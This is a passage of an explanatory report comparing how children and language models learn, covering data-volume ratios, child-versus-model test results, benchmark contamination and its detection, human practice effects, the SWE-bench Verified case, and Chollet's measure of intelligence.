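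- **Kind of text.** Only about 40% of the first BabyLM corpus was intended or suitable for children, partly because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children exist. Participants may also substitute their own data. Child-directed speech made up about 10% of GPT-BERT's training data and none of the data behind the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track.
- **Everything besides words.** The models in these tracks learn from text alone, without a voice, a face or an object to point at.

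The kind of text models are trained on seems to affect their performance surprisingly little. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either Wikipedia or conversations with children got the same BLiMP score, though another study found an advantage for a child-oriented mixture. If speech to children is especially easy to learn from, these models mostly do not benefit from it.

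Recordings of a child's life address the third difference. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong of New York University and colleagues trained an AI system on recordings from a camera worn by a baby. The magazine article *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* presents the result as evidence that machines can learn in a way similar to people. The design has an advantage over BabyLM because the model receives words together with the scenes in which a real child heard them. But it also has limits that changing the model cannot remove. It covers one child, a camera cannot record touch, and the model learns only from the recordings, whereas the baby could reach for a ball and see what happened, or babble and get an answer.

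### Comparing the learning curves

Researchers can also leave the children's and models' backgrounds unequal and measure how each group's score rises with experience. The resulting curves show how much experience each group needed to reach a given score and whether additional experience becomes more or less useful, which final scores alone can't show.

Frank's 2026 study does this for vocabulary. It uses repeated reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The parents ticked the words that their child said. Frank then fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t:

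odds = c · t^κ

The constant c combines the child's efficiency with the difficulty of the word. The exponent κ (kappa) shows whether learning speeds up. Every month of listening adds the same amount to the odds if κ = 1, but later months add more if κ is greater than 1.

Suppose a child has a 20% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months, or odds of 0.25. With κ = 1, the odds at 20 months are 0.25 × 20/18 = 0.28, a chance of 22%. With κ = 12, they are 0.25 × (20/18)¹² = 0.89, a chance of 47%.

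The average κ for the five groups of children was between 10.6 and 13.3. A model with κ fixed at 1 fitted the data much worse. It spread the learning of these early words over ages from 5 months to 21 years, whereas the accelerating model's range was 14 to 35 months.

To trace the curve, Frank trained ten GPT-2-style language models on each of 18 amounts of conversation with children, ranging from half a million to 24 million words. The largest amount is about what a three-year-old has heard. For these models, κ was about 1. Each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining avoidable error, whether the model had been trained on 1 million words or 12 million.

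A single ratio cannot describe the difference in efficiency between models and children, because the difference changes as the child grows. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may say "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

The steep curve doesn't prove that children get better at learning from each word, though. Frank measured the children's progress against age and the models' progress against data, which are interchangeable only if children receive input at a constant rate. Memory, processing speed and control of the mouth also mature over these years, and any of them could make a child say more words. Frank acknowledges this and suggests that children also "learn to learn", for example by using the words they know to work out new ones. The data fit both explanations. The tests also differed, since parents reported words that children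 said, while the models were scored on how well they predicted words in text. When Frank applied the models' estimation method to the children's data, κ was somewhat lower but still far above 1, so the estimation method doesn't explain the gap.

### Giving children and models the same test

Most claims about a model's "age" come from one test given at one time. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with 37 children aged 7–8 and 36 aged 9–10 from two schools in the Netherlands. The tests measured theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend.

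The younger children took the Sally-Anne test, a classic false-belief test. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. In a harder version, the child has to say what one character believes about another's belief. The younger children also read seven "Strange Stories" about situations like a white lie, sarcasm or a double bluff. The older children answered questions about longer stories with up to five layers of belief and intention.

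Most models scored below the children overall, but GPT-4 scored above them on all three tests and was close to perfect on the Strange Stories.

The children scored only 0.45 out of 1 on the basic version of the Sally-Anne test and 0.225 on the harder one, although many children pass a basic false-belief test at the age of four. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. The children had to read the story on a screen and type their answers, and explaining the answer earned two of the three points for each item. A child who correctly typed "in her box" but gave no useful explanation got only 0.33. GPT-4 therefore beat children whose scores partly measured reading, typing and patience, which do not limit a language model.

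The models may have had another kind of advantage, because their training data probably included the published stories. To check, van Duijn and colleagues wrote one version with new names and objects and another with an entirely new plot. Even GPT-4 scored well below the children on the new plot for the harder Sally-Anne test, but rewriting the Strange Stories made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. Familiarity with the stories may therefore explain part of the models' success, but it doesn't explain all of it.

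These results date from spring 2023, and developers have since released much stronger models, so GPT-4's failure on the new plot is weak evidence of what models can do now. But the problem with the children's scores would be the same for any model.

A more recent experiment had the opposite result. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%.

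Children took only 20 of the puzzles, in one 45-minute class period. There were 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from a single school population. On this short test, Gemini scored above the average three-year-old but about 20 percentage points below the average six-year-old. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds.

Twenty percentage points on a test of 20 puzzles equals four puzzles. A model that can solve half of all such puzzles would get between 6 and 14 right on most random sets of 20, so a different selection could have changed Gemini's "age" by years. The gap between Gemini and the adults is much more reliable because it is based on all 388 puzzles. However, it was measured on models available in January 2026, which newer ones have replaced.

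### An equal score and an equal stage

If a model and a group of seven-year-olds both average 60% on a test of social understanding, that is not enough to show that the model has reached the developmental stage of a seven-year-old. A child's score supports inferences about developmental stage because children's abilities tend to develop together. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that decades of research have linked children's scores on theory-of-mind tests to their social and cognitive abilities in real life. Researchers have only begun to look for such links in models.

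The pattern of errors can also differ when the averages are the same. If the seven-year-olds get 100% of the easy items, 60% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, their average is 60%. A model that gets 60% at every level has the same average, but that pattern isn't typical of children at any age. In the 2023 study, the children's scores on the Strange Stories fell as the stories became harder, while the models' scores generally fell less. Several base models did worse than the children on most stories but better on the hardest. On the layered stories, one small model, FLAN-T5, improved as the number of layers increased.

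Different tests can also give the same model very different ages. Gemini 3 Pro performed between the levels of three-year-olds and six-year-olds on the visual puzzles, but Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% for it on college-level questions in 30 subjects. No child has this combination of abilities, and averaging the two results into a "mental age" would describe neither. It is defensible to claim only that the model matched a stated group of children on a stated test. If the model also makes the same kinds of mistakes as the children, on new items and on several related tests, the comparison provides more evidence about how it reached its answers.

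### What counts as a child's data

The ratio of 700,000 to 1 compares only word counts. Whether it measures learning efficiency depends on what else a child learns from, which researchers disagree about. In the 2023 article, Frank lists three possible explanations for the gap: evolved features of the brain, what children learn through their senses, and how other people talk with them.

Some psychologists hold that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, events and other agents. Chomsky argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate constraints specific to language. Some researchers think language models disprove this, because they learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reject that conclusion, since the models that succeed were trained on far more language than any child encounters, and models trained on a child's amount still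 fail on the disputed constructions. They add that these failures don't prove Chomsky right, because another model without built-in grammar might succeed.

If evolution supplied part of the child's knowledge, the count of 47 million words leaves that part out. One could treat evolution as a long period of training, but nobody knows how to convert it into an equivalent number of words.

The comparison also depends on whether sensory input is counted. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing word counts may mislead, because people hear language in a rich context and models receive only text. As a rough calculation, suppose a child's eyes deliver one megabyte of information a second. Over seven years of 12-hour days, or about 110 million seconds, the child would receive about 110 terabytes. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's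 33 trillion tokens come to 132 terabytes, so the gap measured in bytes is small. But most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next and has nothing to do with language. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight cannot fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues emphasise that children learn by engaging with the world and combining social and sensory cues, while models rely mainly on static text, according to Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI*. This fits the finding that models gain little from transcripts of speech to children, since a transcript leaves out gestures and shared attention. However, the importance of speech addressed to children is uncertain. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that it helps children learn English and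 that overheard speech helps much less, but they also cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of foragers and farmers whose children are rarely spoken to directly.

Measured by language input alone, children are far more efficient learners than models, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. Those who also count evolution, the senses and social contact conclude that children and models have had different kinds of data, so the ratio of word counts doesn't show that the child's method of learning is better. These conclusions can both be right, because the second concerns only the reason children need fewer words. To find out whether the method itself is better, researchers would have to give a model much more of what a child gets, including the chance to act and get responses, and see how much of the gap remains.

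## Finding and correcting earlier exposure to the test

A comparison can also be unfair because one side has already seen the test. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain test items, their answers or close copies. In psychology, a practice effect is a rise in a person's score because they have taken the same or a similar test before. The two have separate literatures, but in both cases part of the score comes from earlier exposure to the test. Either side can have this advantage, so a fair comparison has to check both.

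### Kinds of exposure

Take the question "One train leaves at 9:00 at 80 km/h, and another leaves the same station at 10:00 at 120 km/h. When does the second catch up?" A test-taker may have met this exact question, or its answer (12:00) in a list of solutions. They may have met a near copy, with buses in place of trains. Or they may know only the format, a timed word problem, or the subject, which is speed and distance. What a fair test should remove depends on which of the three claims it has to support:

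| Exposure to | (a) The system has the ability | (b) It learns as efficiently as people | (c) It can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | Remove | Remove | Remove, unless the job repeats the same items |
| Its answer | Remove | Remove | Remove, unless workers can look it up |
| A near copy | Remove, or limit the claim to items of this type | Remove | Keep as many as the job contains |
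| The format | Let both sides get used to it | Equalise | Keep |
| The subject | Keep | Equalise or measure | Keep |

Someone who recalls the answer "12:00" has not shown that they can work it out, but knowing how speed relates to distance is part of the ability being tested. Near copies of questions seen before are the hardest case. Much office work consists of tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, so a test without any near copies would misrepresent the job.

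The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items are kept private so that neither people nor AI systems can see them beforehand. Burnell and colleagues recommend such tests, TasteVal uses unpublished tasks, and some puzzle benchmarks have private sets. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that keeping items private prevents only leaks of the items themselves. A model may still have read the medical case report on which a question is based, news of an event it is asked to predict, or thousands of problems built on the same template. It may also find the answer during the test, on the web or in files that the researchers forgot to remove. A crowdworker at home can also search the web or ask a chatbot.

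### How much leaked items raise a score

Suppose 30% of a test's items are in a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others:

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 28.5 + 42 = 70.5%

If people who have never seen the test average 65% on both kinds of item, the model appears to beat them by 5.5 points overall, but it trails them by 5 points on the clean items.

If researchers find only some of the leaked items, the model's score stays partly inflated. Suppose a test has 100 items, 30 of them leaked, and the model scores 95% on the leaked items and 60% on the rest. If the researchers find and drop 15 of the leaked items, the model's score on the other 85 is (15 × 95 + 70 × 60)/85, or 66.2%, which is still above the human average.

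The calculation also assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest, but items that many websites have copied may be easier. If the model would have got 80% of them right anyway, its score without the leak would be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66%, and the leak added 4.5 points instead of 10.5.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, directly measured how much exposure raises scores. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary entry in a private list, so a model without the list could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the entries for a different half of the tasks, so that every task was scored both with and without exposure. Without exposure, models got about 25% right, as expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, even though the training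 repeated each entry 32 times. A model can therefore be trained on an answer many times and still mostly fail to use it. Because the effect varies this much, researchers cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount.

The average gain was 6.3 points on both the original and the reworded tasks. Changing the structure of the database or the names in the code interface still left a gain of about 4 points.

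### Practice and coaching in people

According to *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that people who retake an ability test score on average 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations higher the second time. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 62nd.

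The gain depends on how similar the two tests are. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of computer-written test items, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternative versions. If the versions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as for an identical test. Singh's models behaved similarly, so changing the names and numbers in an old test is a poor way to remove the effect of earlier exposure for either humans or AI systems.

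More attempts bring further gains, up to a point. *Polygenic scores for executive functioning as predictors of performance improvements* cites a meta-analysis of 122 studies in which people scored 0.3 standard deviations above their first result on the second test and 0.5 above it on the third, after which scores levelled off. In *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002) found that scores rose at both the second and third attempts among 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, which adjusts surgical patients' scores for practice, cites evidence of practice effects up to seven years later.

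Results from job applicants may overstate the gain from practice, because people usually retake a test after a bad result, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one even without practice. Repeaters are also not a strong group despite their practice, since many of them, like those who retook the Illinois bar exam, were weaker candidates the first time.

Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007) found in *Retesting in selection* that candidates' scores rose more when they had coaching as well as practice. These larger gains are harder to interpret because a course can teach the subject itself as well as tricks that work only on the test, and only the tricks are a problem for claim (a).

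Human baselines often rely on crowdworkers, and those who take part in many studies may have seen an experiment's basic design before, even if the items are new. For example, in one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The puzzle is supposed to measure whether people resist the wrong answer, and someone who has seen the explanation no longer has to resist it.

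On a longer test, earlier exposure probably has a modest effect on the human baseline. If a third of the workers have a 0.4 standard deviation advantage, the group's average rises by about 0.13 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. That could change the result of a close comparison but would not explain a 20-point gap. Researchers can ask participants what they have seen before, or test for it, as Webson and colleagues did.

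### Searching the training data

The most direct way to look for contamination is to search for the test in the training data. A researcher cuts each item into overlapping runs of words, often 13 words long, and looks for each run in the training text. If enough runs match, the item counts as leaked. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most companies do not publish their training data. Some search the web instead, but the training data may leave out pages that are online and include text that no longer is.

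Even with full access to the training data, a text search misses test items that have been reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share a test item's underlying problem but not its wording. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. When they applied the filters that developers have publicly described, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

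Exact copies of test items can also go undetected. Olmo's training data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this.

Removing every leaked item from a test may not be enough, either. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of test items. They trained models on data containing that share of duplicates, all drawn from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores on the other half, which had no duplicates in that data, rose by 10 to 11 points. This resembles the gain people get when they have already taken a different version of a test. The experiment shows what this much contamination can do, but it doesn't show that contamination raised Olmo's published score, because the researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they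 searched.

To make searching easier, the makers of a test can put a long random string, called a canary string, in every file. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string, and if a model can reproduce it, a file with the string was almost certainly in its training data. But this works only if developers apply the filter and every copy keeps the string. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Someone who pastes a few questions into a forum is unlikely to include the string, so a model that cannot reproduce it may still have been trained on the questions.

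### Asking the model to complete an item

When the training data are secret, researchers can test whether the model has memorized the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the model the opening of each problem, such as the first 60%, lets it continue, and counts how many continuations match the real text exactly. It also checks whether the continuation contains the correct answer, which suggests memorization because the prompt did not include the whole question.

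The method can miss contamination because a model may not reproduce a text it was trained on. *KMMMU* (2026) describes such a test on Korean exam questions. Recent models received the first 35% of each question and usually did not attempt a faithful continuation, which is little evidence of what was in their training data.

It can also report contamination where there may be none. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in two ways. A web search flagged 13.8% of them. A completion test, in which six models had to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong answer, flagged 72.5% on average. But a good reader can often guess a missing word. Anyone who knows some biology can complete "Plants make sugar from carbon dioxide and water by ___" without having seen the sentence. The test flagged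 DeepSeek-R1 most often, although that model never reproduced a missing word or answer exactly. The 72.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many questions the models had memorised.

A completion test needs a comparison with material that the model is less likely to have memorised. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which Liang and colleagues asked models to name files in software projects. Accuracy reached 76% for projects in the SWE-bench coding benchmark and 53% for other projects. Only the 23-point difference is evidence of special familiarity with the benchmark.

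### Comparing old items with new ones

Researchers can also look for the effect of exposure on scores by comparing a model's results on items published before its training cutoff (the date when its training data end) with its results on items published later. Much lower scores on the later items suggest that the older ones had leaked into the training data.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline in scores on recent medical and dental exams. Several models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main reason for the high scores, provided the exams did not become easier.

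Comparing different models across a cutoff is less reliable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models too old to have seen a benchmark with models that could have seen it. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the 12 models was old enough. In a larger collection, the older models were also much weaker, so the researchers could not separate the effect of exposure from differences in ability.

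They then compared each model's answers to original and reworded items, and checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 points relative to the reworded items, while training only on legitimate practice material made almost no difference. As expected, the method failed for models trained on the reworded items. It also needed a correction for difficulty, because on one benchmark the new wording was harder and even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items.

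The rankings of 47 publicly released models were almost identical on original and reworded items. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination had raised most models' scores by similar amounts. This supports using the rankings to choose between those models, but it doesn't make the models' scores comparable with people's. If contamination adds five points to every model's score and none to people's, the models stay in the same order but all gain five points relative to the human baseline.

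Instead of rewording old items, researchers can write a parallel test, made of new items that match the old ones in style and difficulty. The best-known early example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People at the company Scale AI wrote its 1,205 problems, without using language models, to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers.

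Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and several model families did worse at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to lose more points, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the strongest models of the time lost few or no points, and even a model that lost 6 points solved over half of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated an ability that the models did have.

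Zhang and colleagues checked whether the two sets were equally hard by giving 14 people 15 minutes on each. The participants solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The new problems were, if anything, easier, so difficulty probably does not explain the models' lower scores on them. With only 14 people, though, the check could have missed a small difference.

Parallel tests also do not remove familiarity with the format or with common types of problem, because the new items imitate the old ones. A private test becomes a little less private with each use, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers.

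### Correcting for difficulty with human scores

Suppose a model scores 85% on old items and 70% on new ones. The fall of 15 points could mean that the old items had leaked, that the new items are harder, or both. The model's scores alone cannot separate these explanations. If people who have met neither set score 80% on the old items and 76% on the new ones, the new items are 4 points harder for them. The model's excess drop is:

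(85 − 70) − (80 − 76) = 15 − 4 = 11 points

Without the human scores, one would attribute all 15 points to exposure. The estimate of 11 relies on several assumptions:

- **The new items are harder by the same amount for both sides.** If they contain longer numbers, which slow people down but do not trouble the model, the human scores overstate the difficulty for the model. If they contain diagrams that only the model finds hard, its fall may have nothing to do with exposure.
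- **People have not practised on the old items.** If practice accounts for 2 of the 4 points by which people fell, the new items are only 2 points harder, and the excess drop is 13.
- **The new items are clean.** If the model has met close copies of them, its score of 70 is too high and the estimate of 11 is too low.
- **A point means the same at every level.** This fails near the top of the scale. If a model scores 98% on the old items, a test that costs people 4 points may cost it only half a point, because it gets so few items wrong.

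Chance can also affect the results. The margin of error on the model's 15-point fall alone is about 11 points either way with 100 items in each set, and under 4 with 1,000.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) made this kind of correction using real contestants' results. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong US school pupils. They also knew the score a contestant needed for a given rank in each year. A model that matched a particular rank in 2025 should match the same rank in 2024, unless it had an advantage on the older problems.

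Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than expected from the human results, and one scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent competition. The contestants took each edition when it was new, so they could not have practised on its problems. The method assumes that the contestants of both years were equally strong. The researchers also found that 8 of the 2025 AIME problems, mostly easy ones, had already appeared online in a similar form, so even a new competition can contain problems that resemble earlier ones.

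### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability for more than a year. It has 500 tasks from public software projects. The model receives a description of a real bug and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task description and the exact code change.

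The test also had faults that made memory more valuable. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A programmer who writes a correct repair under another name fails, while a model that has memorized the original repair can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them used memorized information about when the project had introduced an option that the tests needed but the description did not mention. A human baseline on such tasks would understate people's ability.

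OpenAI's examples prove that some exposure occurred but do not show how much it raised the scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that effect. They found signs that each model they tested remembered more than 65% of the tasks. They then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, rearranging the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it does. Scores fell by between 6 and 14.4 points. The largest fall came from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage, so that figure probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.

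The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps is more convincing evidence, because the disguise made the model take 76% more steps on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones.

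Most of the fall came from renaming, which removes two kinds of exposure. A model may remember a particular repair, or it may be familiar with a project such as Django, a popular tool for building websites. Renaming everything would also slow down an experienced Django developer. For claim (c), familiarity with the project is a legitimate part of the job, so the fall of 6 to 14 points is probably too large a correction.

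OpenAI first recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Memorised code can also affect newer coding tests. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which models build whole programs from a description, measured the share of their code made up of 12-token sequences that also appear in the original program. That share exceeded half on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5, but on no task for any of eight other models. Contamination may therefore differ more between these models than it did among the older ones that Xiao and Cheng studied.

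### Past papers and legitimate preparation

Law graduates prepare for exams by working through past papers, and nobody thinks this invalidates their results, so it can seem unfair to object when a model has read the same papers.

Angulo and colleagues argue that earlier access counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the ability the score is supposed to measure. A candidate who studies past exams learns the format and the subject but still has to answer new questions, whereas a model that has read this year's exam with the answers can simply recall them. The fair rule is to let humans and AI systems study whatever was available before a certain date and test them on questions written later.

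This rule works for claims (a) and (c), even if the model has read every past paper and the graduate only ten. For claim (b), the number of papers each has read is part of what the comparison should measure.

The objection is stronger when an exam is so predictable that past papers contain a near copy of almost every question. A person who passes by recognising familiar types of question has used the same method as the model, so it would be inconsistent to accept one result and reject the other. Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much people and models depend on this recognition. Before scoring, the researchers choose changes that should not affect the ability being tested, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra sentence. They then report scores on both the original and the changed questions.

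Suppose a model scores 78% on a new paper and 62% on the changed version, while law graduates score 74% and 72%. The model would still pass the exam and beat the graduates on papers of the usual kind. But a client whose case does not resemble a past paper should prefer the graduate.

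## Using unfamiliar tasks to reduce the advantage of prior knowledge

New questions prevent a model or a graduate from recalling answers, but both can still use everything else they have studied. To compare how efficiently they learn, which is claim (b), researchers often look for a task that neither has learned, such as an invented puzzle, a game with unknown rules or a question about next month's news.

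An unfamiliar task reduces the advantage of prior knowledge, but no task removes it. Suppose a puzzle is to find the number that follows 2, 4 and 8. The answer is 16 if each number is double the last, and 14 if the steps grow by two each time. Both rules fit the three numbers, so a solver who picks 16 is relying on some idea of which patterns are likely. More generally, the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner does well only if its assumptions suit the problems it is given. The designer of a fair test therefore has to decide which assumptions to allow and check that both the humans and the AI systems have them.

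### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the complaint that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can "buy" almost any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet's alternative, efficiency at acquiring new skills, takes into account both what a system starts with and what it experiences. For a single task, a simplified version of the formula is:

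intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks and many possible courses of training, and gives more weight to the tasks that people value. Chollet measures three of the quantities against the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the share of that information that the system has before it starts on the task.
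- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not yet absorbed. Further repeats of something it has already learned do not count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can get neither from its priors nor from the simplest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if whatever worked in training also works in the test.

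Suppose two systems reach the same skill level, scored as 1, on a task whose shortest solution contains 100 bits of information. System A starts with 50 of those bits, receives 10 more in training and supplies the remaining 40 itself. In the simplest case, its intelligence on this task is 0.4/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.67. System B starts with 10 bits, receives 20 in training and supplies 70, so its intelligence is 0.7/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 2.3. B needed twice as much experience as A, but it counts as more intelligent because A started with half of the solution.

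Nobody can calculate these quantities for a brain or a large language model, and Chollet accepts that fully measuring priors is impractical. He advises comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same range of tasks, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill. The test should also list all the knowledge it assumes, and assume no more than people are born with.

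Chollet takes that list from Core Knowledge, the theory that infants are born with basic expectations about objects (they persist and move as wholes), agents (they pursue goals), small numbers, and simple geometry. A test limited to these expectations has to avoid words, arrows, pictures of cats, and games like chess, which people learn about later.

### Taking away what people know

Instead of giving a machine more knowledge, researchers can take some away from people.

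In 2010, people recognised photographs much better than programs did. Parikh and Zitnick, in *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, asked whether this was because people had a better learning method, more training data or a better way of describing what they saw. They reduced each photograph to a list of numbers, such as how much of each colour it contained, and displayed the list as a grid of coloured blocks. Online crowdworkers studied some labelled grids and then sorted new ones into the same categories. Knowing about kitchens did not help them, because the grid for a kitchen looks nothing like a kitchen. Ten standard learning programs received the same numbers.

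The people lost their lead over the programs, and the best program beat them on every set of images. They did about as well as one of the simplest programs, which copies the label of the most similar example. Their accuracy stopped improving after 4 to 16 examples, while the programs kept improving as the number of examples rose towards 100.

Parikh and Zitnick conclude that people's advantage on real photographs comes mainly from the features they pick out. The result is good evidence that people have no general talent for sorting patterns, but it does not measure how fast they learn. Accuracy on one task ranged from 34% to 50% depending on how the researchers drew the numbers, so the display may have lowered people's scores. However, the reported human scores came from only the most accurate quarter of the workers, which would have raised them.

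Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, limited in stages how much players could use their prior knowledge. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its layout or rules. For each version, they recruited 120 new crowdworkers and told them which keyboard keys to use but not what the goal was.

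| Change to the game's appearance | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
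| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All this visual knowledge is useless | 20 | 40 |

The last version took people 11 times as long as the first. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up, enough that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different hurt performance most. Knowing that keys open doors helped less than knowing that a distinct object is worth investigating.

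This game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a machine. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers replaced the pictures with unfamiliar textures, people needed about 6,500. A program that learned by trial and error needed about 4 million for either version. The ratio of the program's actions to people's fell from about 1,300 to about 600 because people needed more key presses, although the program had not learned any faster.

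Even this program had some built-in knowledge. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. The reported averages include only successful runs, which makes the program look better than it was.

Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

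Early comparisons on Atari video games had the same problem. DQN, the DeepMind system that made these games a standard test in 2015, trained on about 38 days of play for each game. The professional tester who provided the human baseline had about two hours of practice, so DQN had about 450 times as much. But the tester had also spent a lifetime learning about balls, walls and enemies, which the two-hour figure doesn't count. Later systems closed the gap in playing time. In 2021, EfficientZero trained on about two hours of play for each of 26 games, and its median score across the games was above the human tester's. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead, which let it learn much more from each minute of play.

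### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, based on Core Knowledge. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one task, the first grid of each pair is a symmetrical pattern with a piece missing, and the second is the completed pattern. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to draw the whole answer. Every task has its own rule, and 200 are private.

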